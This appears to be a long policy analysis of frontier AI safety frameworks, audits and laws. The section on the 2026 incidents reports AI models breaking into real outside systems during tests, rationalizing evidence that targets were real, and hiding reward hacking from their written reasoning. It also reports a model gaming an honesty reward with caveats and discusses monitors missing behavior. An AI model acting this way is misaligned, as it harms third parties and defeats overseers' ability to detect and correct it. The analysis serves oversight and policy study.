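The greater danger is that customers, insurers or courts will take a certificate as proof that an AI system is safe. American judges made a similar mistake when they accepted an employer's grievance procedure as evidence that the employer had not discriminated. ISO 42001 does not present certification as proof of safety, but a buyer who sees the certificate on a sales page may not know that it covers only a management system. The gap between better governance and lower risk could be wide. In Simons and Broniatowski's simulation, only 22 of the 57 responses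 that improved governance plausibly reduced risk.

Nobody yet knows whether certified AI developers cause less harm than similar uncertified ones. Researchers could get part of the answer by adapting the test of the card industry's scanners. They could build an AI agent with known faults, such as a tendency to obey forged emails, put the company running it through certification, and count the faults that remained afterward.

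## Frontier AI developers: published safeguards and the failures of 2026

Many of the companies in the surveys rent their AI from a few developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These developers build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. They therefore meet new risks before their customers do and have fewer proven controls to copy. Most have published policies on how they will manage the worst risks. In 2026, several disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during security tests.

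### Safeguards that also improved the product

The earliest widely used safety method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, came out of product development. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will rank highly. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) describes how researchers first used the method to train agents in games and physics simulators. OpenAI then used it to make a language model better at following instructions. Developers now also use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. To find the dangerous requests that a model still answers, they use red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers, and then retrain the model on what the testers find.

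Developers therefore had a commercial reason to adopt this control early, regardless of which risk mattered most. Spelda and Stritecky argue that it suits product development but cannot guarantee safety, because raters are inconsistent and no set of tests can cover every request. Few controls in any industry could guarantee safety, however, and a method that prevents most harmful answers is still worth having.

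Governments then asked developers for more, and fifteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. Apple joined them in 2024. At a summit in Seoul that year, developers promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which state the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and the safeguards that each level of capability triggers. At least 12 companies had one by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). The frameworks dealt mainly with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act on their own.

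Some of the new tests led companies to strengthen older controls, which made the two complements in the economists' terms. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out that their latest models would help someone make a biological weapon. As a precaution, all three reported tightening their security, restricting how people could use the models and monitoring use in real time.

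### Twelve safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework could score from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, with 0 meaning that it did not mention the practice. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "may consider." One researcher graded most of the criteria, another graded those on governance, and two more checked all the grades for consistency.

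| Area | Lowest and highest company | Median | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% to 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 5% to 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 5% to 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 7% to 49% | 20% | 75% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The researchers chose a demanding standard, so differences between areas and between companies are more informative than the scores themselves. A score of 20 percent, for example, does not mean that a company did only a fifth of what was reasonable.

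Measures against model theft varied most. Amazon scored 74 percent, with nearly three pages on its security systems, including the encryption standards. Microsoft came next with 49 percent. Both companies run large cloud-computing businesses, so they probably described protections they already had. If so, their scores reflect legacy tooling, although xAI and Naver gave no details of their security and scored zero.

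All the companies scored poorly on loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. The median score for measures against it was 6 percent, and the highest was OpenAI's 30 percent. Cohere said it left out risks from autonomous models because studies of them were "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency." This is the argument that no good control exists yet. It was defensible in 2025 but became harder to defend in the summer of 2026, when other developers' models began acting outside their instructions on real networks.

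### Were better controls available?

Stelling and colleagues calculated the last column of the table by combining the highest scores that any company earned on each criterion. A company that copied its competitors' best governance provisions would score 75 percent. The median actual score was 20 percent, and the highest was 49 percent.

| Governance provision | Best score | Companies scoring 10% or less |
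|---|---|---|
| Committee of managers responsible for AI risk | G42, 90% | 10 of 12 |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | 9 of 12 |
| Oversight by a board risk committee | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | 9 of 12 |
| Executive in charge of AI risk | Anthropic, 75% | 8 of 12 |

The 75 percent figure weakens the excuse that nothing better was available. Companies can appoint a risk officer or tell their internal auditors to examine AI without inventing anything, and at least one competitor had already publicly promised each of these provisions. The excuse is stronger for risk analysis, where even the best provisions combined would reach only 39 percent. For example, no company had stated how likely a catastrophe of a given size would have to be before it considered the risk unacceptable.

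The figure probably overstates what one company could achieve. Grading involves judgment, and the highest of 12 uncertain grades tends to be too generous. Some provisions may also be redundant when combined. And SaferAI, which produced the evaluation, had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that earned the top mark for its risk committee. But even if the true figure were 60 percent, most companies would be far below it.

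A simple preference for the familiar does not explain the gaps in governance, because internal audits and risk committees are much older than AI and large public companies commonly have both. Microsoft earned its 50 percent just by stating that its usual internal audit also covered the framework. Seven companies, including Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, did not mention internal audit. One explanation is that the developers' engineers knew security and testing well but may never have thought of asking the auditors. A less charitable one is that auditors and risk officers can obstruct a product launch that senior managers want. The frameworks cannot show which explanation is right, but the companies were more willing to describe how they decide whether to release a model than to let someone independent challenge the decision. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50 percent for that description.

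All these scores are based on what companies promise, so a company would score badly if it didn't publish its practices, however excellent they were, and could score well even if it broke its promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the test results that its framework called for. The rankings also depend on the evidence used. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, while the website AI Lab Watch, which also considers companies' research and other conduct, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20.

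Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, so its 34 percent rating applies to an older policy. Stanford HAI's 2026 index reports that developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades how much they disclose about their models, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025. Changes to the companies and questions in the Transparency Index could explain some of the fall.

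### Watermarks and model weights

Bengio and colleagues cited a study in which companies did worst at protecting model weights from theft and best at content provenance, which means marking AI-generated images and sound so that people can tell where they came from. This looks like a clear counterexample to the claim that companies favor familiar controls, because protecting weights is a classic security task and provenance marking is a newer practice.

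In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched the public documents of all 16 companies that made them for evidence up to the end of 2024. The average company scored 53 percent overall. The average was 92 percent for provenance but 17 percent for weight security, on which 11 companies scored zero.

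Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, so a company that guarded its weights closely but published nothing about it scored zero. The researchers acknowledge that secrecy can be part of good security. Provenance marks, by contrast, are useful only if outsiders know how to read them.

The scoring also raised the average for provenance because half of the companies made no models that produce images or sound, and they got full marks for having nothing to label. The other half averaged 84 percent, still the highest for any commitment. On weight security, companies that largely did not build models could score zero, even though Wang and colleagues considered the commitment a poor fit for them. Meta also scored zero, but it was giving away the weights of its main models.

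Secrecy less easily explains the study's results on bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Many software companies run them, and the commitments called for bounties that covered AI. A bounty has to be public to attract reports, yet eight of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment, and the average was 34 percent. Some of the eight may have had no bounty program. Any that did had not publicly extended it to AI, even though bounties were a familiar control that outsiders could easily check.

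The study therefore provides little evidence about whether developers neglected the security of their weights. Later evidence from one developer suggests earlier gaps in security as well as serious effort. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company decided in April 2026 that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, paused most new product features, and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data. In this case a familiar control displaced other work on a large scale, though much of that work was commercial.

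### Capability scores and safety scores

Developers publish far more about what their models can do than about how safe they are. Stanford HAI checked which benchmarks, or standard tests, developers had reported results for on seven leading models, most of them from late 2025. Across the seven models, developers had published 36 of 63 possible results on nine capability benchmarks, and five of 63 on nine benchmarks for safety, fairness and truthfulness. Only Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had results for more than two of the latter nine.

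Developers run their own safety tests and red-teaming, so Stanford HAI does not conclude that they ignore safety. But they seldom report the results in a form that outsiders can compare. Fairness results can be hard to compare, since what counts as fair in hiring may not be fair in medicine. This is less of a problem for tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

Commercial incentives probably explain much of the gap. All 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' study reported their models' capabilities, which also help sell the models. Like the refinery manager in the multitask model, companies put their effort into the results that earn a reward. Customers can easily see which model is better at programming, but not which is less likely to exceed its instructions.

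### Claude models on real networks

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three other organizations during tests. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in records that the first search had missed. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) reported that Meta had confirmed a similar event, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) reported that Google had as well.

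In each of Anthropic's four incidents, a model was taking part in a hacking exercise against a fictional target. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that block such behavior in its public products. Switching them off is reasonable only if the model cannot reach real systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. One model published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Another reached a real company's database, which held several hundred rows of data. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had contacted by the time of its report had not noticed anything.

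Isolation, or cutting a dangerous system off from other networks, is one of the most familiar controls in computer security. It was also needed, since Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if it had worked. The company had chosen the right control but had not made sure it was in place. Woods and Seymour similarly concluded that ordinary companies' security depended more on how they ran a control than on whether they had it.

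Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on this one layer of protection. Its security drive that spring had overlooked tests, especially those run in partners' environments. It had reviewed most tests only afterward, by running automated checks on a sample of the records. Sampling can easily miss rare events. The first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system. A review of a random tenth of those runs would have had a 47 percent chance of including any of the six.

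### A configuration error or bad judgment?

In its July report, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a model failure. The company reasoned that the models had attacked real systems because they had been told that everything was simulated. It was somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

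Two months later the company largely withdrew this account. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their task recklessly. Researchers had replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious software, mostly carried on when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The model that had stopped by itself had done so by luck, since it continued the attack in most of the replays. Claude Opus 4.7 did better in one respect, attacking much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorized the attack.

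The first diagnosis classed the incidents as a kind of problem that security staff knew how to fix. Anthropic had good reasons to publish quickly, and it did mention the models' behavior in July. But a company that stopped at the first diagnosis could have closed the connection and checked its settings without changing the models' judgment.

Closing the connection would not always be possible, either. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet, so isolation could not have prevented the unauthorized actions the model took there. OpenAI's models had found a previously unknown flaw in an environment that was supposed to be sealed.

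Developers often describe their safeguards as layers, so that one catches what another misses. How much a second layer helps depends on whether it still works when the first has failed. For a test environment,

chance of harm = chance that isolation fails × chance that the model attacks a real system once isolation has failed.

In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built to be solvable only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and newer models about 30 percent. If isolation failed in one test in 1,000 and models attacked real systems at those rates, harm would occur in one test in 1,250 for Mythos 5 and about one in 3,300 for the newer models. At an attack rate of 1 percent, it would occur in one test in 100,000. The simulation was designed to tempt the models, so the true rates are probably lower in ordinary tests.

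The instructions may have made matters worse by linking the two layers. Once isolation failed, the statement that there was no internet access became false and gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks testers to replace "You do not have internet access" with "You should not access the internet," which is still useful when the connection is open.

Newer controls also failed. Anthropic's behavioral tests before release gave no warning of misconduct this serious, partly because none combined evidence that the setting was simulated with evidence that it was real. The company has since added such tests. It also tested several automated monitors on the incident records. Its new live monitors caught the behavior reliably, but a monitor that relied on the models' written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat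 the systems as simulated. METR, an independent evaluation group, has agreed to investigate, with access to Anthropic's records and staff.

Isolation and monitoring limit what a badly behaved model can do, but they don't explain why it behaves badly. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks contributed, since a model that earns rewards by cheating may learn to put success above everything else. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not go as far.

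This experiment is better evidence for a particular control than the survey data on companies, because the researchers changed one thing and compared the results. It supports checking training tasks for loopholes, an unglamorous control specific to AI. Anthropic had already frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month in April 2026 and found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks. Even then, some flawed tasks stayed in use because human reviewers had dismissed automated warnings as false alarms. The experiment used a simulation and an extreme set of tasks, so it does not establish how much of the summer's misconduct came from loopholes in training tasks.

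### A penalty that changed the wording

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of problems such as reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task, for instance by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

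Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

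Anyone who tracked the wording alone would have reported a 61 percent improvement, which was misleading. Of every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 were silent and 89 were mentioned. If the total rose by 26 percent, the same amount of work at the end would contain 126 shortcuts, about 46 silent and 80 mentioned. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth.

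The result resembles the injury rate at Texas City, except that BP's injury count measured a real harm, while Google's penalty made the model's reasoning less useful to staff for noticing the problem. The run was small and did not contribute to any product. In a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty likely caused the change.

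As with isolation, developers already knew the right rule, but that did not ensure that their software followed it. Bengio and colleagues had warned in 2025 that giving a model feedback on its reasoning could lead it to conceal suspicious steps. Google's policy is not to give such feedback. Anthropic also tries to avoid it, but found in 2026 that it had given such feedback by accident in a fraction of its training runs.

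Rewarding a visible sign of good behavior can fail in the same way. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was piling disclaimers and caveats onto its answers, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anyone who judged honesty by the number of caveats would have thought the model was improving. The company discarded three days of training and changed the tasks.

### The model OpenAI did not release

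OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) gives no test scores, but the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards for alignment, or how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

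These tests are a newer kind of control than isolation or access rules, and they address the behavior that went wrong in the summer's incidents. Unlike the ceremonial evaluations that Meyer and Rowan described, they also changed an expensive decision. OpenAI held back a finished product, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted only the appearance of testing. A grade based on documents can miss a lot, since OpenAI's framework scored only 30 percent for measures against loss of control, yet the company acted on a closely related concern.

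Outsiders still cannot tell how good the tests are, because they do not know how many models have passed that should have failed, or whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have caused harm. The timing may also have contributed to the outcome, since OpenAI had disclosed a serious incident only two months earlier and another would have been very damaging to it. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and may have been safer, but a company can also learn to pass its own tests, as merchants learned to pass their scans.

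OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, so it could also relax the standard. Among the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded, OpenAI's and Anthropic's both allowed for this through clauses that let the company judge its safeguards by comparison with competitors' practices. Under its framework, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection.

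## Frontier AI laws: what each would make companies prove

OpenAI set its own standard for GPT-6.1 Astra and could have set a lower one. Frontier AI laws take some of that choice away from developers, but they require different kinds of evidence. The mildest require a company to publish a safety policy. Others require it to follow the policy, meet a standard someone else wrote, pass a test before release, or let government staff examine its models. The evidence required affects which controls companies build, because they will hire the staff they need to provide it, such as writers to produce a document for the government or testers to help pass a required test.

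### Europe: broad duties and a detailed code

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk." It presumes that a model has such risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, *From Principles to Rules*, 2024). They must also secure the models against theft. The Act does not specify a particular test or a passing score.

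Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer writes a framework, follows it, and sends the AI Office a report on each model. The report must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. Developers usually need independent evaluators as well, but those that cannot find qualified ones are exempt.

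Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that has not signed must still meet the Act's duties and show the AI Office in some other way that it does. The AI Office can also demand access to a model and evaluate it directly.

The duties began to apply in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, a year later the Commission could start fining developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. By late 2026 that power was only a few months old, so it was too early to tell how much evidence the AI Office would require before accepting a developer's explanation.

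### California and New York: keeping published promises

American states took a narrower approach. After California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, state legislators moved from liability toward transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise describes an emerging consensus that developers should publish and implement safety frameworks.

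California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. It has similar requirements and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

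Neither law sets a minimum level of safety, requires an independent audit or places government evaluators inside a company. They do make it risky for a company to publish a policy and ignore it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. But the risk is small for a company that promises little. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded mostly scored poorly, so much of what the states can enforce is vague. Legal penalties could encourage companies to replace "we will" with "we may consider" when they next revise their frameworks.

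### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three stronger measures, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, announced the original version in July. That version would have required independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, as the Foundation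 for American Innovation explained. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version drops that provision but still relies on independent verification organizations and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent verifiers, but it would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards before the companies released them or used them internally. Testing before internal use is important because unreleased models can also do harm, as the break-ins during security tests showed.

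| Law or bill | What a company must show | Who checks | Outside standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | It evaluated the model, reduced the risks and, if it signed the Code, followed its framework | AI Office, often with independent evaluators | Broad duties, no fixed passing score |
| SB 53 | It published a framework and followed it | State attorney general | None |
| RAISE Act | It published a framework and followed it | New state office and attorney general | None |
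| FRONTIER Act, revised | Its model stood up to independent evaluation | Private verifiers and a federal regulator | None that binds |
| MONITOR Act | Its model deserves approval before release | Private verifiers and a federal regulator | The regulator's approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Its model meets government standards before any use | Government evaluators inside the company | Government standards |

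The stricter measures depend heavily on staff who can judge the evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that a proposed federal requirement to test models before release would constrain developers only as far as the testing agency's capacity allows. An understaffed agency would have to delay every release or accept developers' own tests. If it accepted those tests, a license could prove less than California's published framework, because outsiders can read the framework.

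### Detailed rules and broad principles

Schuett and colleagues compare two ways of writing a safety requirement. A principle might state that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities with a specified procedure. Rules give companies more certainty and cost less to enforce. They also make it harder for companies to avoid a requirement by deciding that it does not apply to them, as employers have done under New York City's hiring law.

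A rule can outlast the reasons for it, as password expiry did. One of Schuett and colleagues' sample rules would require developers to train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers already used that method because it made their products better, so in 2024 the rule would have been easy to write and obey. But it would have done little to stop a model from breaking into real computers during a test. A developer that found a better method would also have needed the legislature's permission to switch.

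Principles suit a regulator that knows which harm it wants to prevent but not which control will prevent it. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles for most of frontier AI, closely overseeing how companies apply them, and adding rules as knowledge improves. They base this on several assumptions, including that risks are changing quickly, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.

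The weakness is that a company can decide for itself what the principle means. Nearly every developer would describe its models as safe and secure. Schuett and colleagues accept that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so they want close oversight and an urgent increase in regulators' capacity. Without those, a principle leaves companies as free as they would be with no law, while giving customers the impression that companies are being supervised. A legislature that does not intend to pay for the oversight would probably do better to pass a few imperfect rules.

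The choice can also vary by requirement. A deadline for reporting incidents can be a rule because anyone can check whether it was met. A requirement to restrict access to model weights is also close to a rule, because security staff know how to do it. Checking whether a model will stay within its instructions is much harder to reduce to a procedure, and a premature test could become the kind of audit that New York's employers bought.

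### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear plant operators and aircraft makers have long used safety cases, and Marie Buhl and colleagues proposed them for AI in *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024). A company making a safety case has to state what "safe enough" means, argue that the system meets that standard, attach evidence and say where the argument applies.

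This design addresses the main fault of a checklist: a company can complete every item without asking whether the items cover the danger. Suppose a developer wants to test a model's hacking skills with the model's safeguards off. In its safety case, the developer might claim that the test cannot damage outside systems because the test environment has no internet connection. It would then have to attach proof that the connection was closed. Anthropic relied on the same claim for its tests in 2026, and the claim was false. A reviewer who asked for proof might have discovered the problem in an afternoon.

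The reviewer might also have accepted a partner's assurance without checking it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although engineers had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. Those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they wrote the document to confirm that. This record was the kind of familiar evidence that Levitt and March warned about, and it revealed little about the risk of a rare fire.

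AI developers have even less history to draw on, and they control most of the evidence. A safety case built on a model's good behavior in tests must also account for the possibility that the model recognized the tests. A law could reduce the risk of empty paperwork by paying a separate team to attack the argument. In the hacking example, that team would try to reach the internet from inside the test environment. This is expensive, but without it the safety case is mostly an untested argument.

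### Checking whether a company follows its own framework

SB 53 requires companies to follow their frameworks but leaves the state to find out whether they do. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines how an independent reviewer could check this. Anthropic and G42 had committed to such reviews by May 2025.

Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees perform better when they expect an audit, and may tell an outsider about problems they have not reported to senior managers. Some developers judge their own risks partly by what rivals have released, so credible audit evidence that a rival is keeping its promises could also remove one excuse for weakening a safeguard.

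The label "third-party review" covers very different checks. In the most minimal version that Homewood and colleagues describe, a large accounting firm reads public documents and organization charts. The company announces that a review took place and delays nothing if the result is bad. In the most comprehensive version, the accounting firm and technical experts examine monitoring systems and code every year. The company publishes a summary and holds back certain decisions until it complies in key areas. A law that required only "an annual third-party review" would allow the minimal version, and most companies would have good financial reasons to choose it.

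Even the comprehensive version is limited, because a company can follow a poor framework perfectly. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework would keep risk acceptably low. In the terms used earlier for payment-card audits, a compliance review raises the share of covered weaknesses that a company fixes, but it doesn't raise the share of total harm that comes from covered weaknesses. A company with a detailed, demanding framework is also more likely to fail its compliance review than a company with a vague one. Reviews therefore need an externally set minimum for what a framework must contain, or they will reward companies for promising less.

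Homewood and colleagues also worry about leaks. One study they cite found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Letting reviewers examine model weights or training methods gives thieves another way to steal them. Logging what reviewers open and keeping the most sensitive files on the company's premises would reduce this risk, and companies' security teams already know how to run both controls.

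### Wider audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors judge a company's practices against regulations and the industry's best practices as well as the company's own policies. The auditors would examine misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction. They would look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

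Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, so that a buyer can tell a light audit from a thorough one. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies considerably on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, because it gives the auditor greater access to confidential information and covers the company as a whole. At level 4, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically feasible, so a law that required them now would lead to either no audits or mislabeled ones.

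Audit conclusions would also expire. If an auditor approved a model on the assumption that it had no internet access, the approval would lapse automatically once the developer gave it access. The certificate that Target received two months before its breach had no such condition.

Auditors still need a standard to audit against. Financial auditors have detailed accounting rules, but nobody has agreed how often a model may exceed its instructions in a test before the model fails. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. This would help with self-serving tests, but two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A developer that chose its auditor would then have good reason to find out in advance which measures each auditor preferred.

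Brundage and colleagues anticipate this and want standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for lenient auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The best evidence for such changes is the experiment in Gujarat, where random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements sharply reduced false reports. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to inspect the auditors, modeled on the American board whose inspections Liu linked to fewer data breaches. Several of their 28 affiliations are groups that evaluate AI systems and might gain work if the law required audits, but their proposals on payment and inspection would make it harder for auditors to do poor work.

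Private auditors may not be necessary. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five frontier developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. The SAFE AI Act draft takes roughly this approach. But governments have trouble paying enough to hire people AI companies also want. New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law also shows that a public checker can be as passive as a private one. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verifiers, supports using private auditors and warned, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, against writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place."

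### Auditors hired before the standards

The White House has already started a version of this experiment. On September 29, 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In December the companies agreed to deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company must hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by December 31, but has until January 31, 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place.

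The auditors will therefore arrive a month before the standards. This order makes some practical sense, because finding a qualified auditor takes time and an experienced one could point out gaps in the draft standards. But an auditor who helps write the standards will later be checking its own work, which the payment-card council forbids its assessors to do. Each company also sets its own minimum, and the auditors have no deadline to finish anything.

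Hiring an auditor is the easiest of these commitments to prove, since a signed contract is enough. By New Year's Day the White House will probably be able to announce that all six companies have complied. The first audit that causes a company to delay or change a model would be more useful evidence.

### Incident reports

Incident reporting collects evidence of what has gone wrong, whereas the other designs rely on people's judgment about what could go wrong. It directly addresses the shortage of experience that Levitt and March described, because five developers that share their near misses can learn from each other's mistakes before anyone is hurt. Reports can also show a regulator that a required control does not address the actual harm.

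California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will give them 72 hours. These deadlines are easy to enforce once everyone agrees that an incident has occurred.

The definition of a critical safety incident causes more difficulty. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, unless a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude models entered real organizations' systems, but nobody was injured, and Anthropic did not find that the models had tried to conceal anything. A developer's lawyer could reasonably conclude that the state laws did not require a report.

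Anthropic disclosed those events anyway, and they were the ones other developers most needed to learn from. Limiting a law to serious harm would be like requiring a refinery to investigate explosions but not the eight earlier releases from the same stack. The June draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of did not require actual harm, according to FPF, but it also left out the provision on deception. A better definition would not require actual harm, and would include deception and any unauthorized entry into an outside system.

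If a wider definition makes companies report every odd event, they may send thousands of trivial reports, and a small office could miss the important one. Companies may also look less hard for incidents if finding one leads to bad publicity. Anthropic found its four incidents only by searching its records. If it had not looked, regulators enforcing a mandatory reporting law would have received no report and recorded no violation. Penalties should therefore be much heavier for failing to search than for finding and reporting a problem late.

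### Liability

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens. The SAFE AI Act draft would hold developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If a model broke into a stranger's database, its developer could owe damages even if the developer had followed every procedure. The government would not have to know which control was needed, because the developer would have a financial reason to find out. In the multitask model, liability raises the reward for effort that auditors cannot see.

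Liability works poorly for the largest harms because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company's expected payment is at most $500 million. A $1 billion control that removed the risk would be worth buying for society but not for the developer's shareholders.

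Liability also depends on judges, who might accept an audit certificate as evidence of care, much as they accepted grievance procedures in discrimination cases. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harm would give the other requirements consequences, provided that companies that meet them get no blanket exemption. It adds that the proposal it examined states this as a single principle and leaves the hard work of writing a usable standard for later.

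### A limit on perplexity

A dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 brought many of these problems together. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, followed on November 30 with an essay calling for standards that would keep people in control of the future.

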